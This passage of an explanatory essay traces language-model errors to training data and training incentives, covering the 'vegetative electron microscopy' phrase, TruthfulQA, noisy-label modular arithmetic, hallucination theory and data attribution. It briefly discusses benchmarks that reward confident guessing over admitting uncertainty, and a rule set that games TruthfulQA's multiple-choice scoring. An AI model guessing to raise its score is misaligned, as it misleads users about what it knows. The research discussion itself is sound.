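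The scanning fault is well supported, since a Google search for the phrase turns up the 1959 article. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) report the same fault in two articles from the 1950s. But they also found the phrase in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, before language models were in common use. They attribute these to a translation error, because the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

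The dot explains why so many of the authors are from Iran, which the 1959 article doesn't. It also fits a correction in which the publisher MDPI changed "vegetative" to "scanning" in one of the papers. It is still only a good guess, because none of the three authors Retraction Watch asked for comment replied.

Another publisher, Elsevier, at first denied that there was an error. Its editor said the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov pointed out that the paper was about cellulose from bacteria, not plants, and Elsevier later issued a correction.

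Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, released in 2024, still produced it. This is good evidence that the later models had learned it.

It is less certain where they learned it. Snoswell and colleagues compared what they knew about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. GPT-3's training data included a filtered version of Common Crawl, while GPT-2's came from a different collection. But GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and a large model can reproduce a rare phrase that a small one can't, even if both were trained on it. OpenAI has not published the data,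 so outsiders can't search it.

Completing a snippet also differs from using the phrase in new writing. If the snippet comes from a paper that contains the phrase, the phrase is the correct continuation. To find out whether models mislead scientists, an investigator would have to ask a model for new descriptions of experiments and count how often it writes "vegetative" instead of "scanning", which is far more common in print. The phrase became more frequent in papers in the 2020s, but nobody has shown that a model put it into any of them.

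### Why repeat the myth and not the truth?

Unlike the rare phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", the superstition about mirrors is familiar to almost everyone. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) studies popular falsehoods of this sort and defines an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that has a high probability in the text the model learned from. As a contrast, the paper gives GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123, where the correct product is 152,643. That wrong answer is not common on the web, so the error arose because GPT-3 had not learned to multiply.

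A larger model predicts its training text better, so it should make fewer mistakes in multiplication, but for the same reason it might repeat popular falsehoods more often.

To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They tried the first batch on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model first. An answer counted as truthful if it contained no false claims, so "No comment" counted as truthful.

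The best result came from GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A person with internet access, who answered 250 of the questions, scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. This may be partly because larger models gave more definite answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror," which Lin and colleagues counted as true but uninformative. However, larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a vague answer could not help them.

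The models might also have answered falsely for reasons unrelated to popular belief, such as unusual wording. Lin and colleagues checked this by changing one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these altered questions, so the form of the questions was not the main problem. Rephrasing the original questions also changed the scores little. These results are reasonable evidence that many of the false answers were imitative, but Lin and colleagues inferred that the falsehoods were common in the training text without counting how often they appeared.

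The finding about size is now mostly of historical interest, because among recent models the more capable ones tend to score higher. This is probably because companies now train their models further on examples or ratings of good answers, which Lin and colleagues expected to help. Scores still vary widely among small models. *TriEval* (2026) reports 40% for Llama 3 8B, 63% for Mistral 7B and 83% for the best model it tested. It used only 30 questions, so Mistral's true rate could easily be between about 46% and 78%. Claude Haiku scored zero because it wrote explanations when the test required single letters.

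Multiple-choice scores also call for caution. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple set of rules could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, because the true and false answers differ in style. Models scored about as well on the updated version released afterwards, so they had probably not been relying much on these differences.

The web also contains the truth about mirrors, so the presence of the myth doesn't fully explain why a model repeats it. Suppose that 60% of the relevant texts say that smashing a mirror brings bad luck and 40% say that it only leaves broken glass. A model that matched the data perfectly would give the myth a probability of 60%. But Lin and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which means that the software always picked the most probable token. If each answer were a single token, the output would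 be the myth every time. The data would explain why the myth was more probable, but the truth would never appear because of how the software picked tokens.

The largest GPT-3 model was more truthful when the instructions in its prompt encouraged truthful answers than when they didn't. Its weights and training data were the same in both cases, so an explanation of why it gave a myth rather than the truth also has to mention the prompt.

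Some of GPT-3's false answers draw on training text that was not mistaken. For example, it said that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics. These laws come from Isaac Asimov's stories, and the error arose only when GPT-3 used them to answer a question about the real world. Asking why people believed the falsehood would not explain such an error, because nobody needs to have believed it.

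### Removing the errors and keeping the rule

No one knows exactly which falsehoods were in GPT-3's training data, or how often they appeared. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, avoided this problem by adding the errors to the training data themselves. They trained small networks on *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. On their 97-hour clock, 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 − 97 = 13.

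There are 97 × 97, or 9,409, pairs of numbers to add. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half the pairs and replaced the answers to 35% of those with random numbers. The network therefore saw about 4,700 sums, of which roughly 1,650 had random answers. It learned to reproduce nearly all of them, right and wrong, but it was also nearly 100% accurate on the pairs it had never seen, so it had learned the rule as well as memorizing the exceptions.

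Researchers already knew how such a network can follow the rule. It turns the numbers into waves and gives each possible answer q a score of roughly

score(q) = average over neurons of cos(2πf(m + n − q) / 97)

where m and n are the numbers to add and f is a whole number that sets the frequency of a neuron's wave. If q is the right answer, m + n − q is either 0 or 97, so every cosine equals 1 and the score is 1. For any other q, some cosines are positive and others negative, and they nearly cancel.

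A neuron that contributes to this calculation should have weights that rise and fall in a regular wave. Doshi and colleagues measured this by breaking each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and calculating

regularity = Σⱼ|cⱼ|⁴ / (Σⱼ|cⱼ|²)²

where cⱼ is the strength of wave j. The result is 1 if all the strength is in one wave and 1/97 if it is spread evenly over all of them. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high values and one with low values.

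The researchers then removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least regular. The network gradually stopped reproducing the wrong answers but stayed accurate on the correct training examples and on new pairs. When they started with the most regular neurons instead, the network lost the rule but kept reproducing the wrong answers. These opposite effects are good evidence that the network stored the errors and the rule largely in different neurons, whereas either removal alone might only have shown that the network was fragile. In the language models that wrote wrong signs in determinants, by contrast, the same layers contributed to both errors and correct answers.

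The researchers could also prevent the network from memorizing the errors. With strong enough *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights during training, the network followed the rule even for the sums whose training answers were wrong. Its accuracy on the training data fell to about 65% because the researchers still marked it against the corrupted answers, but its arithmetic became nearly perfect. Increasing the penalty further eventually destroyed both the rule and the memorized errors.

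This is about as complete an explanation of an inherited error as anyone has. The researchers knew why the data contained the errors, where the network stored them and how to remove them, but they left open how training produced the two groups of neurons.

The main doubt is whether popular falsehoods behave like random ones. Each wrong answer in the experiment was an isolated exception that the network had to memorize separately, but a myth appears in many texts that agree with one another. If the researchers had added 1 to every answer in which m was even, the errors would have followed a rule, and the network might have learned it with the same kind of regular neurons. Weight decay might then not have removed any of the errors. The network was also never trained on both a right and a wrong answer to the same sum, whereas a language model can be trained on both sides of a dispute about mirrors.

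In *IRepair*, Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to remove toxic language from language models with 800 million to 1.6 billion weights. They treat toxic language as one kind of error that comes from training data. Using a set of toxic examples, they calculated how much small changes to each layer's weights would affect the probability the model gave to the text. They then retrained only the most sensitive layer, reselecting it as training went on. This reduced toxicity 43.6% more than the closest alternative and disrupted the models' general performance 46% less.

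Imtiaz and colleagues report that "error density" was 773% higher in the top fifth of the layers than in the rest. But their measure shows where a small change would most affect toxic text, which isn't necessarily where the model stores it. They also did not test false statements. Toxic text is undesirable whether or not it is true, so their results don't show that a model stores myths separately from facts.

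### False answers from true data

Correcting every falsehood in the training data would not stop models from making false statements. In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models would make false statements even if their training text contained no mistakes. To produce only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell them from false ones. It can do this for a fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday, only if it has seen that fact in training.

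Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthdays it gives only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of these *singletons*, here 20%, to estimate the probability that the next statement would be about someone new. If many people appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

About a fifth of further questions about birthdays, drawn in the same way, would then be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If it imitates its training text by naming a date, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right on each of these, so it will be wrong on nearly 20% of all the questions. The errors are about people missing from the data, and we use the singletons only to estimate how many such people to expect.

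Kalai and colleagues prove a more exact version. If s is the share of singletons and N the number of statements, then with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures how poorly *calibrated* the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. The theorem needs only a weak form of this. The answers that the model considers more likely than a certain threshold must be about as common in its own output as in the training text.

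For a perfectly calibrated model and 100 million statements, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%. For one million statements with the same share of singletons, it is less than 8%. The often-repeated conclusion that a model will be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

The main objection is that a program could avoid ever stating a false birthday by looking birthdays up in a database and answering "I don't know" whenever it found nothing. The theorem allows this because such a program is badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues accept the point and say that these errors are inevitable only for *base models*, which have had no training beyond predicting text. Ordinary training makes base models fairly well calibrated, since a badly calibrated one could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. But further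 training can make calibration worse, as it did for GPT-4, so the theorem doesn't explain why a finished chatbot still invents birthdays. An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), has the same limit.

Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation for finished chatbots. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than an honest refusal. They propose telling models to answer only if they are more than 90% sure and deducting nine points for a wrong answer, which would give the same guess an expected score of about −9. Their analysis shows that guessing raises expected scores on most of the tests, but not how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from companies' efforts to do well on them.

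Neither account explains why DeepSeek-V3 answered 3 July and not some other date. Both concern how often models will be wrong, and the theorem would hold for any kind of network. The study of familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found features that suppress the model's default apology, comes closer to explaining a single answer. It concerns the parts of the model that produce errors, so it is compatible with the accounts of how often errors occur.

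Invented answers remain common. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models available in 2026 named software packages that don't exist. The rates ranged from 3.63% of the packages that Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in a 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%. GPT-5.4-mini also refused 31.5% of the requests, and its rate was the lowest of the five, at 2.15%, when counted per response instead of per package. It made fewer false statements partly by declining to answer, as Kalai and colleagues would expect.

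Whether a model repeats an error is a rough guide to whether it inherited the error or invented it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts, while GPT-3 and later models from two companies consistently completed the snippets with the same nonsense phrase. But a model can also consistently make a mistake it didn't copy, just as the pupils with faulty subtraction rules did.

### Finding the texts behind an answer

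To find out whether a text caused a model's answer, we could train the model again without that text and see whether the answer changes. For a large model this is far too expensive to do for each text. *Data attribution* methods try to estimate the result without retraining, and *influence functions* are the best-known example. For a training set of n texts, the estimate is

change in output ≈ (1/n) × g · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

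Here ∇L(z) is the change in the weights that most quickly makes text z less probable. H describes how sharply the loss on the training data as a whole rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and g is how much the output depends on each weight.

A model with only one adjustable weight is enough to see how this works. Suppose that it learns from ten texts about broken mirrors, six of which repeat the myth and four of which don't, and that its weight is the logit of the myth relative to the truth. It will give the myth a probability of 60%. For one of the texts with the myth, the three quantities are g = 0.24, H = 0.24 and ∇L = −0.4, so the estimated change is

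(1/10) × 0.24 × (1/0.24) × (−0.4) = −0.04

Removing that text should lower the probability of the myth from 60% to 56%. If we retrain the model on the other nine texts, five of which repeat the myth, the probability is 5/9, or about 55.6%, which is very close to the estimate.

The estimate is much worse for all six texts together. Adding up the six estimates gives a fall of 24 percentage points, to 36%, but a model trained on only the other four texts would give the myth a probability of zero. The formula assumes a small change, and removing more than half of the training data is a large one. This is a serious problem for popular falsehoods because they appear in many texts, and each text seems unimportant on its own even if together they are the whole reason for the answer.

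The formula has further problems with real networks, because it assumes that training has settled at a well-defined best set of weights. In 2020 Samyadeep Basu, Philip Pope and Soheil Feizi compared such estimates with the results of retraining and found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google tested a more recent method on a language model with 8 billion weights. It was better than an ordinary keyword search at finding passages that influenced the model's answer, but worse at finding passages that state the fact in that answer.

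The text that makes a model repeat a falsehood can therefore be different from the text that states it. Searching the web for "vegetative electron microscopy" shows where a model could have encountered the phrase, but not which pages it learned the phrase from. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-2 is a coarse kind of data attribution, and it can't separate the effect of the training data from the effect of model size. Researchers could separate these effects on a small scale by training two identical models on the same web pages, but removing the pages that contain the phrase from one model's data. If only the model trained on those pages completed the snippets with the phrase, the pages would be enough for a model to learn it, though GPT-3 could still have learned it from another source.

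### Asking the people who wrote the data

Even if we could trace an answer to exactly the texts that produced it, its origin alone would be no reason to reject it, as with other debunking explanations. Correct answers, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, also come from the training data.

Tracing a model's answer to its training data discredits the answer only if people would have written it even if it were false. Someone who put the wrong capital in an atlas would soon be corrected, so what atlases say about capitals depends on the facts. But people repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck without checking whether it does, and a translator who misses a dot will write "vegetative" whatever kind of microscope the scientists used. To judge the answer, we therefore need to know something about the people who wrote the training data, as well as what they wrote.

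Shared training data does give us a reason not to treat each model's answer as independent evidence. When ten models have learned from largely the same web pages, their agreement may add almost nothing to the evidence in those pages, whereas agreement among ten people who measured the moon independently is strong evidence. GPT-3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 all completed the snippets with "vegetative electron microscopy", but their agreement doesn't show that the technique exists.

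When an error was in the training data, we still have to explain why people wrote it, just as we still have to explain a pupil's bug after finding it. How much is left to explain depends on the question. A difference in training data would be a good answer to why GPT-3 produces the phrase when GPT-2 doesn't, and we wouldn't need to know anything about Persian. To explain why anyone writes "vegetative" instead of "scanning", we need to know about the dot that distinguishes the two words in Persian, but not how GPT-3 works inside.

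The same is true of removing the error. Correcting the scan of the 1959 article today would not change a model already trained on it. Filtering the phrase out of the data for a new model would work, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that it would also remove articles like theirs, which warn readers that the phrase is nonsense. A model that learned from those articles might use the phrase correctly, as an example of a mistake.

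Tracing the error back to the people who wrote it may also become harder. If scientists use models to write or translate papers, future models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. An investigator who asks why the data contain an error may then have to explain another model's output before finding a person's mistake.
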